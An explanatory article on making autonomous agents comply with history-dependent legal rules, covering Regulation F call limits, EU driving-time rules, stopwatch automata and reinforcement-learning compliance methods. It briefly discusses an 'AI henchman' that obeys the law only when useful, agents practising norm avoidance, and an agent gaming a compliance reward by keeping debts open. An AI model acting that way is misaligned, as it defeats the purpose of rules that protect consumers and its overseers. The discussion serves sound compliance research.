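# How autonomous agents can comply with legal rules that depend on their own action history

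## Legal rules that depend on what the agent has already done

A legal rule is history-dependent when its application to an act depends on what the same actor did earlier. Whether a trucker may drive this afternoon depends on the hours already driven this week, and whether a company may telephone a customer today can depend on how often it called last week. A speed limit is not history-dependent, because the car's current speed and the road it is on are enough to determine whether the driver is speeding. People and firms have long used logbooks, calendars and compliance departments to follow history-dependent rules. Companies now hand many of the acts these rules govern to autonomous agents, meaning software that chooses and carries out steps without a person approving each one, so an agent's next step must be lawful given its earlier ones.

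### A voice agent under the call-frequency rule

Debt collectors in the United States already use AI voice agents to call people. Futurism, citing a WIRED report, described a call from "Eve", a voice agent of the company ProCollect, to a Seattle man about a $266 dispute with a former landlord, which he said he had already settled. Eve asked whether he would like to pay by card or bank transfer. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of early 2025, AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting late borrowers to repay. When calls are cheap and few succeed, collectors may be tempted to place more, which can violate federal law.

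Regulation F, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, forbids debt collectors from calling "repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". Because phone logs don't show intent, the regulation adds two numerical limits. It presumes a violation if the collector calls a particular person about a particular debt more than seven times within seven consecutive days, or calls within seven consecutive days after a telephone conversation with that person about that debt. A collector who stays within both limits is presumed to comply. The CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* gives these limits with official commentary, and they also appear in the official online text, the eCFR's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020), current to 16 July 2026.

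Applying these limits takes careful bookkeeping. The day of a conversation counts as day one of the seven-day wait, so after a conversation on Friday 14 August the collector has to wait until Friday 21 August to call again. The same wait applies if the consumer placed the call. An unanswered call counts toward the limit if the telephone rang or the call reached voicemail, but not if the line was busy. Calls that the consumer has agreed to in advance are left out of the count for up to seven days, and the consent ends early if the consumer revokes it or has another conversation with the collector about the debt.

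Calls are also counted separately for each debt. In one CFPB example, a collector pursues a medical debt and two credit card debts from the same consumer and places 21 unanswered calls in seven days. Because the collector may assign each unanswered call to any one of the debts, it can assign seven to each and keep the presumption of compliance. By contrast, three student loans under a single account number count as one debt and allow seven calls in all.

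New information can change whether a past action counts under a rule. Suppose the collector calls a number on Monday and Wednesday, then learns on Thursday that it belongs to a stranger. Those two calls no longer count as calls to the consumer. A program that had stored only a running total of calls could not correct it, because it would have no record of which calls went to that number.

Both presumptions are rebuttable, meaning that evidence can overturn them. One call on a Wednesday and six on the Friday stay within the limit of seven, but making six in one day may help to prove harassment. If a call about a settlement drops and the collector redials at once, the second call breaks the seven-day wait, but the dropped connection counts in the collector's favour. A call to announce a "one-time only" discount does not count in the collector's favour if it could have kept the offer open, because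 it created the urgency itself. A general ban on harassment also applies across all media. Seven unanswered calls together with a stream of unsolicited emails would probably violate it, even if neither the calls nor the emails would do so alone. A program with a good record can therefore compute which presumption applies, but the count alone does not determine whether the collector broke the law.

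### Terms

A *trace* is the ordered record of an agent's acts and the events that bear on them. The voice agent's trace contains each call's date, number, debt and outcome, and the consents, refusals and wrong numbers that change how the calls count. The *look-back window* is the past period whose acts count when someone applies the rule.

A *prohibition* forbids an act, and an *obligation* requires one, usually by a deadline. A collector breaks a prohibition the moment it does the forbidden act, such as dialling for the eighth time. It breaks an obligation by letting the deadline pass, which software that only inspected outgoing calls would miss. A *trigger* is an event that brings a prohibition or an obligation into force. The conversation on 14 August is a trigger because the collector has to wait after it, when it could otherwise have called the next day.

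### Kinds of history-dependent rule

The seven-call rule is a count limit with a short window, but some count limits have no window. When a collector contacts a third party, such as a neighbour, to find out where a consumer lives, Regulation F allows one communication with that person. However much time has passed, a second is lawful only if the neighbour asks for it, or if the collector reasonably believes that the first answer was wrong or incomplete and that the neighbour now has correct or complete information.

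Accumulated-time limits apply to the total time spent on an activity. The standard example is the European Union's regulation on driving and rest times, which caps a truck driver's hours at the wheel. The trace has to include start and end times, and an act that was lawful when it began can become unlawful if it continues too long.

The seven days of silence after a conversation are a waiting period, in which a recent event bars an act until enough time has passed. Regulation F also has the reverse, a permission that lapses with time because the act is safe only if something happened recently. A collector can protect itself against liability for a text message that reaches the wrong person by following set procedures. According to the eCFR text, one of these applies when the consumer has used the number to text the collector about the debt and has not opted out. Either the consumer's latest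 text from that number, even if it is the only one, must fall within the past 60 days, or the collector must have confirmed within that time, using a complete and accurate database, that the number has not been reassigned to someone else since that text.

Other rules impose a duty because of an earlier act. Section 809 of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act requires a collector to send a consumer a written notice that includes the amount of the debt and the name of the creditor within five days of their first communication, unless that communication contained the information or the consumer has paid. The consumer can also trigger a rule. If a consumer writes that he or she refuses to pay or wants no further contact, the collector may not contact the consumer from then on, with narrow exceptions such as a message that collection efforts are ending. An unanswered call would also violate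 this prohibition, because it covers attempts to communicate, and the FDIC, a federal bank supervisor, counts placing a call as an attempt whether or not the collector reaches anyone.

The American wash-sale rule, in section 1091 of the Internal Revenue Code, denies a taxpayer the deduction for a loss on shares if the taxpayer buys substantially identical ones within 30 days before or after the sale. The rule allows both trades and removes only the tax benefit of combining them. A trading agent that sells at a loss on 1 June, having bought no such shares in the previous 30 days, still cannot know whether the loss is deductible, because a purchase on 20 June would disallow the deduction. The correct report on the sale is therefore "undecided" for the next 30 days, which a simple allow-or-refuse check cannot express.

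Earlier breaches can also raise the penalty for a new one. Federal immigration law sets a range of fines for an employer who knowingly hires unauthorised workers, a higher range if the employer has already been subject to one order for such a violation, and a still higher range after more than one order. The hiring is illegal even without an earlier order. Even an agent that treated fines as just another business expense would need this history to calculate them correctly. The relevant entries in the trace are official findings as well as the employer's own acts.

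### Fixed and rolling windows

Two rules with the same numerical limit can allow very different conduct, depending on the period over which they count. A *fixed window* covers a set calendar period, such as Monday to Sunday, and the count restarts when the period ends. A *rolling window* always ends at the present moment, so it moves forward with time. Regulation F uses a rolling window of seven consecutive days.

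Suppose Congress replaced the rolling seven-day window with a limit of seven calls per calendar week, starting on Monday. A collector could then call a consumer seven times on Sunday and seven more on Monday, making 14 calls in two days without exceeding the limit in either week. Under the rolling window, the first Monday call would be the eighth in seven days, so the collector would have to wait until the following Sunday. In general, a period as long as the window can overlap at most two fixed windows, so a fixed limit of *k* acts permits up to 2*k* in that period, while a rolling limit never permits more than *k*.

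The rolling rule also has a compact arithmetical form. Number the counted calls to one person about one debt in order, and let *d*ᵢ be the day of call *i*. From the eighth call onwards, call *i* exceeds the limit when

*d*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ₋₇ ≤ 6,

that is, when the call seven places earlier lies less than seven days back. One of the CFPB examples shows the edge. The collector calls on Wednesday 1 April, places six more calls between 2 and 7 April, and calls again on Wednesday 8 April. The difference between 8 April and 1 April is seven, so the presumption of compliance holds. A second call on 8 April would be one too many, because the six calls from 2 to 7 April still count.

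A program can track a fixed window with a counter and a calendar. For a rolling window, it needs the dates of the last seven counted calls for each pair of person and debt, and more records if later information can remove a call from the count. The computation is simple, but it is harder to ensure that the dates are available, complete and correctly labelled each time the agent is about to dial.

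### Why the question arises for AI agents

Consumers have calling agents too. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), an AI agent now calls businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for its calls. Conventionally, the person or company behind an agent is held liable for what it does. This gives them a reason to want a compliant agent but not a way to build one.

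*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties of their own but need not have rights. The proposal concerns AI systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. Such a system should refuse illegal orders from its principal, the person or body it works for, and should not use illegal means to serve that principal. The article contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when obedience is useful. A henchman can appear law-abiding for long periods, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being caught with the drugs.

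The proposal would let an agent take some legal risk rather than require perfect obedience to every law. Its case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and it gives criminal, constitutional and basic tort law much higher priority than niche areas. These limits matter for the debt collector because a telephone quota is a very niche rule. Yet an agent doing ordinary commercial work will probably encounter quotas, waiting periods and notice deadlines far more often than constitutional questions.

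*Law-Following AI* argues that because current AI systems can read statutes directly, developers should build agents that follow the law in general and find and interpret the relevant rules themselves. Older legal scholarship mostly imagined that programmers would translate a small set of legal rules into code before deployment, because computers could not interpret ordinary legal language. Evidence on how well AI systems read law increasingly supports the article's approach. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-5, a model since superseded, scored almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal AI.

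Besides reading the law, an agent needs a reliable record of what it has already done. The article's core tasks for a law-following agent include finding the applicable laws, reasoning about them, tracking changes in them and consulting lawyers in hard cases, but not keeping such a record. Without one, an agent that understands Regulation F perfectly still cannot tell whether its next call is the third or the eighth. The record must also include calls made by human colleagues, because the regulation applies to the debt collector, typically a company, and their calls count toward the same limit.

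The workshop participants asked whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who goes by a rule's words, or a purposivist, who goes by its aim. They also warned that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they approve of. In the case of the collector with three debts to pursue, an agent that follows only the two numerical limits may call the same person 21 times in a week, while one that also considers the ban on harassment would stop well short of that. Keeping the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose is called *norm avoidance*, and an agent that pursues a target under a numerical limit always has an incentive to do it.

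Developers can make an agent comply in three main ways. First, they can train the agent to follow the rules, or give a trained language model the rules as text. Both options rely on the agent's *learned policy*, the way of choosing actions that comes from training, to avoid the eighth call. Second, they can compute the law separately with a *rule engine*, a program that applies explicitly written rules to recorded facts and returns what the law forbids, requires or permits. Third, they can place a *monitor* around a learned agent. This program follows the trace and reports whether the agent has kept a rule, broken it or not yet done either. A monitor that can also block, replace or prompt the agent's actions before they take effect is a *hybrid monitor*.

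## How a look-back rule is written so that a machine can apply it

A learned policy, a rule engine and a monitor all need enough history to distinguish a lawful act from an unlawful one. The collector who started on Wednesday 1 April had placed seven calls by the end of Tuesday 7 April and was still presumed to comply. In a companion CFPB example that starts on the same day, the call on Tuesday is the eighth, and Regulation F presumes a violation. An agent that had only the date, the telephone number and the balance owed could not distinguish the two cases.

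### Making the past part of the state

A program's *state* is the information it uses to choose its next step. To apply a look-back rule, the program has to keep some of the trace in its state. Two pasts can share a state exactly when the same continuations are lawful after both, so the program can discard any detail that only distinguishes such pasts.

For the debt-call rule this leaves very little: the dates of the last seven counted calls and the date of the last conversation. Let *t* be today, *s* the date of the seventh most recent counted call, and *v* the date of the last conversation. A new call stays within both limits exactly when

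*t* − *s* ≥ 7 and *t* − *v* ≥ 7,

where a date that does not exist yet counts as long past. Older calls never matter. If the seventh most recent call lies outside the window, so do all the calls before it, and if it lies inside, the window is already full.

The table below shows this test applied to the CFPB's eight-call example, except that here the agent refuses the eighth call. The events from 8 April on are invented.

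| Date | *t* − *s* | *t* − *v* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 1 April, one call | no such call | no conversation | allowed |
| Thu 2, Fri 3 and Mon 6 April, two calls each | no such call | no conversation | allowed |
| Tue 7 April | 6 (since 1 April) | no conversation | refused |
| Wed 8 April | 7 (since 1 April) | no conversation | allowed; the consumer answers and talks |
| Thu 9 April | 7 (since 2 April) | 1 | refused |
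| Wed 15 April | 13 (since 2 April) | 7 | allowed |

On 9 April the count alone would permit a call, and only the conversation of the day before rules it out.

The exclusions add to the data the program must store. In another CFPB example, a collector places three unanswered calls between 1 and 3 June, and on 4 June the consumer emails to say that the collector can call to discuss repayment. The collector then places eight unanswered calls between 8 and 10 June. None of the eight counts, because all fall within seven days of the consent, but a call on 11 June would count. The program therefore also needs the date of the latest consent, and must check that date before adding a call to the list.

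### The memory each kind of window needs

To apply a waiting period, a program has to store one date. For a limit of seven calls per calendar week, it needs a counter with eight possible values, from zero to seven. For a rolling limit of seven calls in seven days, it has to distinguish 3,432 situations, which is the number of ways to spread at most seven calls over the seven days of the window. Each situation needs its own state because each gives the collector a different schedule for regaining the right to call.

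Limits on total time are harder. Suppose a rule allows at most nine hours of driving in any 24 hours. At noon on Tuesday, two drivers have each driven eight hours in the past 24. The first drove from noon to 20:00 on Monday, and the second from 02:00 to 10:00 on Tuesday. If both set off at noon, the first driver's old hours leave the 24-hour window as fast as new ones enter it, so the total stays at eight until 20:00 and reaches nine at 21:00. The second driver reaches nine hours at 13:00 and then has to stop until 02:00 on Wednesday. A record containing only the eight-hour total would not show this difference.

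The program needs the start and end of each driving interval. If interval *i* runs from *a*ᵢ to *b*ᵢ and the window has length *W*, the total at time *t* is the sum over all intervals of

max(0, min(*b*ᵢ, *t*) − max(*a*ᵢ, *t* − *W*)).

A limit of seven calls also limits the list to seven dates, but a limit of nine hours does not by itself cap the number of intervals. A driver could in principle spread the nine hours over 540 separate minutes. The memory stays finite because the clock counts in whole minutes, and a day of 1,440 minutes can hold at most 720 separate intervals.

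### A driver's record as a word

*Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (EUR-Lex, 2006) contains the European rules for truck drivers, and the version in force was consolidated on 31 December 2024. A device in the truck called a tachograph records what the driver does. Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, treat this record as a word with one letter per minute: *d* for driving, *r* for rest and *w* for other work. The word *dddwrr* stands for three minutes of driving, one of other work and two of rest. A two-month record is a word of 87,840 letters.

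Applying the law to a driver then means checking whether the word belongs to the set of lawful words, which computer scientists call *model checking*. Müller and Joosten want a single checker that takes both the record and the law as inputs, so that nobody has to write and validate a new program when the law changes. The language for the law has to balance competing demands. It must be rich enough to express the regulation, it must allow fast checking, and the formal version must be short and natural enough for people to compare it with the statute.

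A rule can look very short if its input already summarises the history. Article 6.1 limits daily driving time to nine hours, but allows up to ten hours at most twice a week. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) write this as a two-line function in Gallina, the language of the proof-checking program Rocq. The function takes a list of the week's daily driving times and returns "true" if none exceeds ten hours and at most two exceed nine. A week of 9, 10, 8, 10 and 9 hours passes, and one with three ten-hour days fails.

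But the tachograph supplies minutes, and most of the work in formalizing the rule from this raw record is specifying how to turn them into daily totals. The regulation measures daily driving time from the end of one daily rest to the start of the next, so the "day" depends on when the driver rested. Whether a rest period qualifies can depend on an earlier one, because a driver may split the regular eleven-hour daily rest into a first part of at least three hours and a second of at least nine.

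### Temporal logic

Many researchers who formalise traffic rules use *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order in time. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) uses the standard version, linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL combines simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the driver is driving", using "not", "and", "or" and "implies". It also has four operators for time: "next" (at the following step), "always", "eventually" and "until". Most rules then take the form "always, if the premise holds, the conclusion holds".

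The debt collector's waiting period fits this form well. If each step is one day, and we ignore a second call on the same day, the rule becomes "always, if there is a conversation, there is no call at the next step, nor at the one after that," and so on for six steps. *Metric* temporal logic shortens this by attaching time limits to the operators, so a single "always within the next one to six days" replaces the list. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) divides 25 articles of Chinese traffic regulation into more than 90 detailed clauses, then uses metric temporal logic to monitor self-driving vehicles' compliance.

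LTL has trouble with totals because it has no operator for adding up minutes. Article 6.2 of the European regulation caps weekly driving at 56 hours, or 3,360 of the week's 10,080 minutes. LTL can express that the driver is driving at minute 500 by using "next" 500 times, so one way to express the cap is to list every permitted pattern of driving and not driving, joined by "or". Müller and Joosten calculate that this list has more than 10²⁷⁸⁴ entries. For comparison, Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, put the number of elementary particles in the visible universe at no more than 10¹⁰⁰.

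That figure is for the written-out list, and LTL can express this one rule more briefly. A formula can directly forbid the 3,361st minute of driving by denying that the driver eventually drives, then eventually drives again, and so on up to 3,361 times. A computer could check this formula, but it is a poor translation of a nine-word rule because no lawyer could read it and its length grows with the number in the statute. Stating the limit in seconds would make it sixty times longer.

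The case against LTL is stronger for the rest of the regulation. *The Second Order Traffic Fine*, by De Almeida Borges, Conejero Rodríguez and colleagues, argued that the European rules fit within a richer logic and might also fit within LTL. But a later paper by the same researchers, *To drive or not to drive* (Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues, 2021), found that an LTL version needs unfeasibly complex formulas.

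Metric temporal logic does not solve the problem of totals either. Its time limits specify when something must happen, whereas the 56-hour rule concerns the total time spent on something, despite interruptions. The standard logics with time limits cannot express such totals. The running time of several of their checking methods also grows exponentially with the largest number in the rule, which Müller and Joosten consider prohibitive when that number is 3,360.

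### A richer logic that is too slow

The richer logic is *monadic second-order logic* (MSO), which allows statements about sets of minutes as well as about every minute or some minute. For example, no LTL formula can express that the number of driving minutes is even. MSO can express this as the existence of a set that contains the first driving minute and every second driving minute after it, but not the last. MSO can also express Regulation 561 fairly naturally.

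Any MSO formula can also be checked with a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states that reads a word letter by letter, moves from state to state, and accepts or rejects at the end. The mathematician Büchi proved that every MSO formula has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the words satisfying it. Once the automaton exists, checking a record takes a single pass.

The automaton can be too large to build. As the formula gets longer, the automaton's size can outgrow any tower of powers of two with a fixed height (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on, with the formula's length at the top). A tower of just five twos gives a number with 19,729 digits. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no other general method avoids this growth. Guintchev and colleagues conclude more generally that a language for law can also be too expressive, because checking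 may then take too long or become impossible.

Finite automata need a very large number of states to track the time limits in the regulation. For the 56-hour limit, an automaton needs 3,362 states, one for each total from 0 to 3,360 minutes and one for any higher total. The limit of four and a half hours between breaks needs 272 values, and each combination of the two totals is a separate state. Tracking both limits therefore takes 914,464 states, and the regulation has many other limits.

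### Stopwatch automata

Müller and Joosten still use an automaton, but they no longer use its states for counting. A *stopwatch automaton* has a small set of states and a set of stopwatches. Its parts are as follows.

- Each state carries a letter. Staying in a state for five minutes means reading that letter five times.
- Each stopwatch is active in some states and paused in the others. It has an upper bound, at which it stops counting.
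- Each transition from one state to another takes no time. It has a *guard*, a condition on the stopwatch values that must hold before the automaton can take it, and an *action*, which can reset or change those values.

The automaton accepts a word if at least one path from its start state to its accept state reads exactly that word. This allows for cases where the law lets a driver count the same rest in different ways. For instance, a weekly rest that spans two calendar weeks may count towards either week but not both. The automaton has a path for each choice, and the record is lawful if at least one path reads the record in full.

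Some stopwatches never run and serve as memory. Such a stopwatch is a yes-or-no flag if its bound is 1, and can count events or store a total if its bound is larger.

### Building Article 7

Article 7 requires a break of at least 45 uninterrupted minutes after four and a half hours of driving, unless the driver takes a rest period. The look-back window starts when the last sufficient break or rest period ends, so the driver's own conduct restarts the count. Müller and Joosten's construction is as follows.

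1. Create three states, *drive*, *break* and *other work*, with transitions between any two of them.
2. Add a stopwatch for continuous driving that is active only in *drive*. Other work and short pauses stop it without resetting it. Its bound is 271 minutes, one more than the limit, so that it can register an excess.
3. Put a guard on every transition out of *drive*: the driving stopwatch must show at most 270. If the driver goes on for longer, the automaton cannot leave *drive*, never reaches the accept state, and so rejects the record.
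4. Add a second stopwatch that is active in *break* and starts from zero each time the automaton enters that state. This captures the word "uninterrupted".
5. Add transitions out of *break* that require at least 45 minutes on the break stopwatch and reset the driving stopwatch to zero.
6. Reset the driving stopwatch on entering a daily or weekly rest, which covers the exception for rest periods.

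The article also lets the driver split the break into a first part of at least 15 minutes and a second of at least 30. The automaton needs a flag to handle this. Leaving *break* after at least 15 but less than 45 minutes sets the flag but does not reset the driving stopwatch. If the flag is set, leaving *break* again after at least 30 minutes clears the flag and resets the stopwatch.

Suppose one driver drives for two hours, pauses for 20 minutes, drives for two more hours and pauses for 30. The first pause sets the flag and the second completes the break, so the driver may now drive for another four and a half hours. A second driver takes the same pauses in the opposite order. The 30-minute pause sets the flag, but the 20-minute one is too short to complete the break, so the driving stopwatch still shows 240 minutes and the driver has only 30 minutes of driving left. Both have driven for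 four hours, paused for 50 minutes and are about to start the engine, so the difference in their remaining time comes only from the order of their pauses.

### The rest of the regulation

The other articles add stopwatches in the same way. For Article 6.1, one stopwatch measures driving since the last daily rest, and a counter that resets to zero each week records how many days went over nine hours. Together they compute the same result as the two-line function, as well as the daily totals that the function takes as input.

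Article 6.3 limits driving in any two consecutive weeks to 90 hours. The weeks are calendar weeks, so the window moves forward one week at a time. The automaton can therefore store just the current week's total and the previous week's total instead of a list of intervals. A driver who drove the full 56 hours last week has 34 hours left for this week.

The most complicated rules concern weekly rest. A driver may shorten a weekly rest from 45 hours to as little as 24, but has to make up the missing hours in one block before the end of the third week after. Under the 2006 wording, which Müller and Joosten formalise, a driver can shorten a weekly rest at most every other week, so a law-abiding driver never has more than two shortened rests to make up at once. A program can track these with two registers for the hours owed and two counters for the weeks elapsed.

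Joosten and Montoya García point out that whether one week is lawful can depend on what the driver did five, twelve or any number of weeks earlier, because making up rest in one week can create a need to make it up again later. No fixed look-back window is therefore safe for this rule. A program that deleted records after, say, eight weeks could give the wrong answer unless it had first carried the open obligations forward in its state. The automaton does this, so it needs only limited memory no matter how far back the dependence goes.

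The finished automaton has 12 states and uses 17 time constants. It leaves out the rules for trucks with more than one driver and assumes that the record begins at the start of a week. Where the text is ambiguous, which happens in several places, the automaton encodes one chosen reading.

Stopwatch automata can express exactly the same sets of words as MSO, and they can be far more compact than finite automata. For any number *k*, there is a stopwatch automaton whose size grows only with the number of digits in *k*, while every finite automaton for the same words needs at least *k* states.

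Some look-back rules cannot be expressed in any of the three. Müller and Joosten imagine an employer who checks at random moments whether an employee has spent at least a third of the time since the last check on a particular activity. The time between checks has no limit, so the count that the program has to keep has no limit either, and the stopwatch's bound has to grow with the record. If the bounds were removed altogether, no algorithm could decide in general whether an automaton without them accepts even an empty record, because two unbounded counters that can go up and down by one are enough to imitate any computer program.

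### How long checking takes

To check a record, the algorithm works through it minute by minute and follows which combinations of state and stopwatch values the automaton could have reached. If ‖A‖ is the size of the automaton's description, |*w*| the length of the record and *B* the number of possible combinations of stopwatch values, the running time is at most proportional to

‖A‖² · *B* · |*w*|.

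*B* is the product of (bound + 1) over all the stopwatches. With *c* stopwatches and a largest bound of *t*, it is roughly *t*ᶜ at most. Doubling the length of the record only doubles the running time, and unlike in several earlier methods, the hours in the statute do not appear in an exponent. Given a record, a variant of the algorithm finds the lawful continuation with the most driving, and its running time has a bound of the same form.

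For the actual constants in Regulation 561, however, the product that stands for *B* is about 6 × 10⁴⁰. Müller and Joosten concede that this casts doubt on whether the method is practical. Going through every combination once, at a billion per second, would take about 2 × 10²⁴ years.

The bound is a worst case that includes many impossible combinations. Written as a stopwatch automaton, the debt-call rule's count limit needs seven stopwatches, one for the time since each of the last seven calls. Each stops at seven days, which gives 8⁷ combinations, or about 2.1 million. Only the 3,432 situations counted earlier are possible, because an earlier call can't be more recent than a later one. A program can leave out the rest by storing only the combinations that a given record can reach.

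A better general bound than *t*ᶜ is probably impossible. Such a bound could still grow quickly with the number of stopwatches, but it would raise the hours in the law to a fixed power, such as *t*² or *t*³, however many stopwatches there are. Müller and Joosten prove that no algorithm achieves this unless a large family of problems that complexity theorists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

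The proof uses a problem known to be hard, which is to decide whether some sequence of *m* letters can be obtained from each of several words by deleting letters. The proof turns any instance of this common subsequence problem into a stopwatch automaton and a record that repeats all the words *m* times. In each repetition, the automaton picks one position in every word, always further right than its last pick in that word, and checks that all the picked letters match. It stores the positions in its stopwatches, one for each word, and accepts if it succeeds *m* times. A fast checker for all stopwatch automata would therefore also solve the subsequence problem fast. Checking stays hard even if the records contain only two kinds of activity, because the subsequence problem is still hard with a two-letter alphabet.

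The theorem applies to a checker that must handle every stopwatch automaton, including ones built from word puzzles. For a single regulation with fixed constants, *B* is fixed and the checking time grows only in proportion to the length of the record. The theorem does not rule out a fast program written for Regulation 561 alone, but such a program would lose the advantage of taking the law as an input and would have to be revised after every reform.

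## The case for training the agent to comply

The best argument for putting compliance into the learned policy is that obeying a rule in an uncertain world takes planning, and training can produce a policy that plans for the rule from the start. For example, a program that checks driving records can compute that a truck driver has 30 minutes of driving left, but the driver still has to decide whether to stop at a half-empty lay-by now or try for the next one, which is 25 minutes away if traffic doesn't get worse. An agent in training can face this kind of decision thousands of times in a simulator, arrive late in some of the runs, and learn how much margin to leave.

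Alcaraz (2026) draws the same contrast in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Methods that reason explicitly about norms often struggle in large, continuous environments, where the consequences of an act are unclear and some breach may be unavoidable. Learning by trial and error works well in these environments. A trained agent can also choose an action in situations that no rule-writer described, although it may be the wrong one.

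### Rewards that depend on history

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step it observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s*′. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of this total for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards *r* plus γ times the value of the best action in *s*′. Over many repetitions, a penalty therefore spreads backwards from the breach to the choices that led to it.

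The standard theory assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, which a look-back rule violates. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the robot's state leaves out earlier requests, it may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making coffee takes. A debt-collection agent without its call history would similarly learn one calling habit for every week, so it would be too cautious after two calls and would break the law after seven.

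The remedy is to add the missing history to the state, for instance as the current state of an automaton that tracks compliance with the rule. Gaon and Brafman show that the agent can learn the automaton by comparing traces that earned a reward with traces that did not. They prove that one version of their method converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided that a finite automaton can recognise the rewarded histories and the agent never stops trying every action. To learn a legal rule this way, the agent would have to break it. That is tolerable in a simulator, but designers can usually supply the automaton because the law is public.

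### The restraining bolt

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, supply it through a separate component. They took the name from a *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do. Their version works through rewards and does not physically block anything:

1. The designer writes each rule in a temporal logic for finite traces and attaches a reward to it.
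2. Software translates each formula into a finite automaton.
3. As the agent acts, the bolt reads the facts that the rules mention and moves the automata along.
4. The agent receives the current automaton states as extra observations. Its reward is the ordinary reward for its task plus the rewards of all rules whose automata are in an accepting state.
5. An ordinary learning algorithm finds a policy for this enlarged state.

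One of the logics they allow is as expressive as the monadic second-order logic that can state the European driving rules.

The agent and the bolt can have different sensors. In one experiment, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where the items and the people are, but it can't recognise anyone or remember who has received what. The bolt requires exactly one drink and one snack for each person and no alcohol for minors, and tracks identity, age and items received. With two guests and four deliveries to make, it took about a minute of simulation for the robot to learn a policy that met these requirements.

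De Giacomo and colleagues prove that, for this kind of problem, the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own observations and the automaton states alone, without perceiving the facts from which the bolt computes those states. The debt collector would need only a signal of its current status under the rule, not the call log.

The proof assumes that, once the agent's observations, the automaton states and the action are known, the current values of the hidden facts do not help to predict the next step. The party roughly meets this condition because the guests sit in fixed, known places, so a location identifies a person. If the guests kept changing seats, a robot that could not recognise faces could not learn which of them was the minor.

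The original restraining bolt rewards compliance, which is a problem for conditional rules. A formula such as "no call within seven days of a conversation" is also satisfied when there has been no conversation. An agent rewarded for each such day could earn more reward by keeping a debt open. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore uses formulas that describe violations and penalises the agent when one comes true. After a violation, the automaton must reset to detect the next one. For a duty with a continuing requirement, such as the seven days of silence, it returns to its previous state, because a second call in the same week is a second breach.

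### Punishment by a legal reasoner

Writing a violation formula by hand is error-prone when a rule has exceptions and definitions. For example, a ban on driving through a red light may have an exception for turning right when it is safe, and "safe" needs its own definition. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) instead detects violations with a theorem prover for a logic of obligations and exceptions. At each training step, software translates the current situation into facts and adds the legal rules. If the prover can derive from these that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty of −1, and otherwise 0.

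The test case was a small version of Pac-Man, with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. Winning earns 500 points, and eating the ghost while it is "scared" earns another 200. The rules forbid eating the ghost only indirectly. They require Pac-Man to be benevolent, define eating a person as not benevolent, and count eating a blue ghost as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. Some also had a filter that removed forbidden moves during the test.

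| Agent | Games won | Mean score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties, no filter | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalties and filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Training with penalties prevented five-sixths of the breaches and lowered the score by about 2%. The filter prevented all of them but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that relied on moves the filter blocked. Neufeld compares the filtered agent to a car that reaches a private road and has to turn back, when a route that avoided the road from the start would have been shorter.

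In a larger maze with two ghosts, Pac-Man can get trapped between them and have to eat one. The agent with penalties ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games and the agent with only the filter ate 43. This fits the idea that training teaches an agent to avoid the trap, but the difference of nine ghosts could be due to chance.

These experiments provide little evidence about memory. The board shows whether a ghost is scared, so the ban does not depend on a hidden past. For a rule that looks back, the prover's facts would have to include the trace. The penalty is also all-or-nothing. If the law requires a driver to rest now or, failing that, at the next stop, a driver who rests at the next stop may receive the same −1 as one who does neither. The 2024 violation formulas can handle such fallback duties because each duty has its own formula and penalty.

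### Spoofing, an offence made up of lawful steps

Sometimes nobody can write the formula. The US Commodity Exchange Act forbids *spoofing*, which means placing an order while planning to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. A spoofer who owns shares might place several buy orders just below the market price, wait for other traders to respond to the apparent demand and push the price up, then sell the shares and cancel the orders. Each order and each cancellation is lawful by itself, and the same steps in a different sequence can be innocent.

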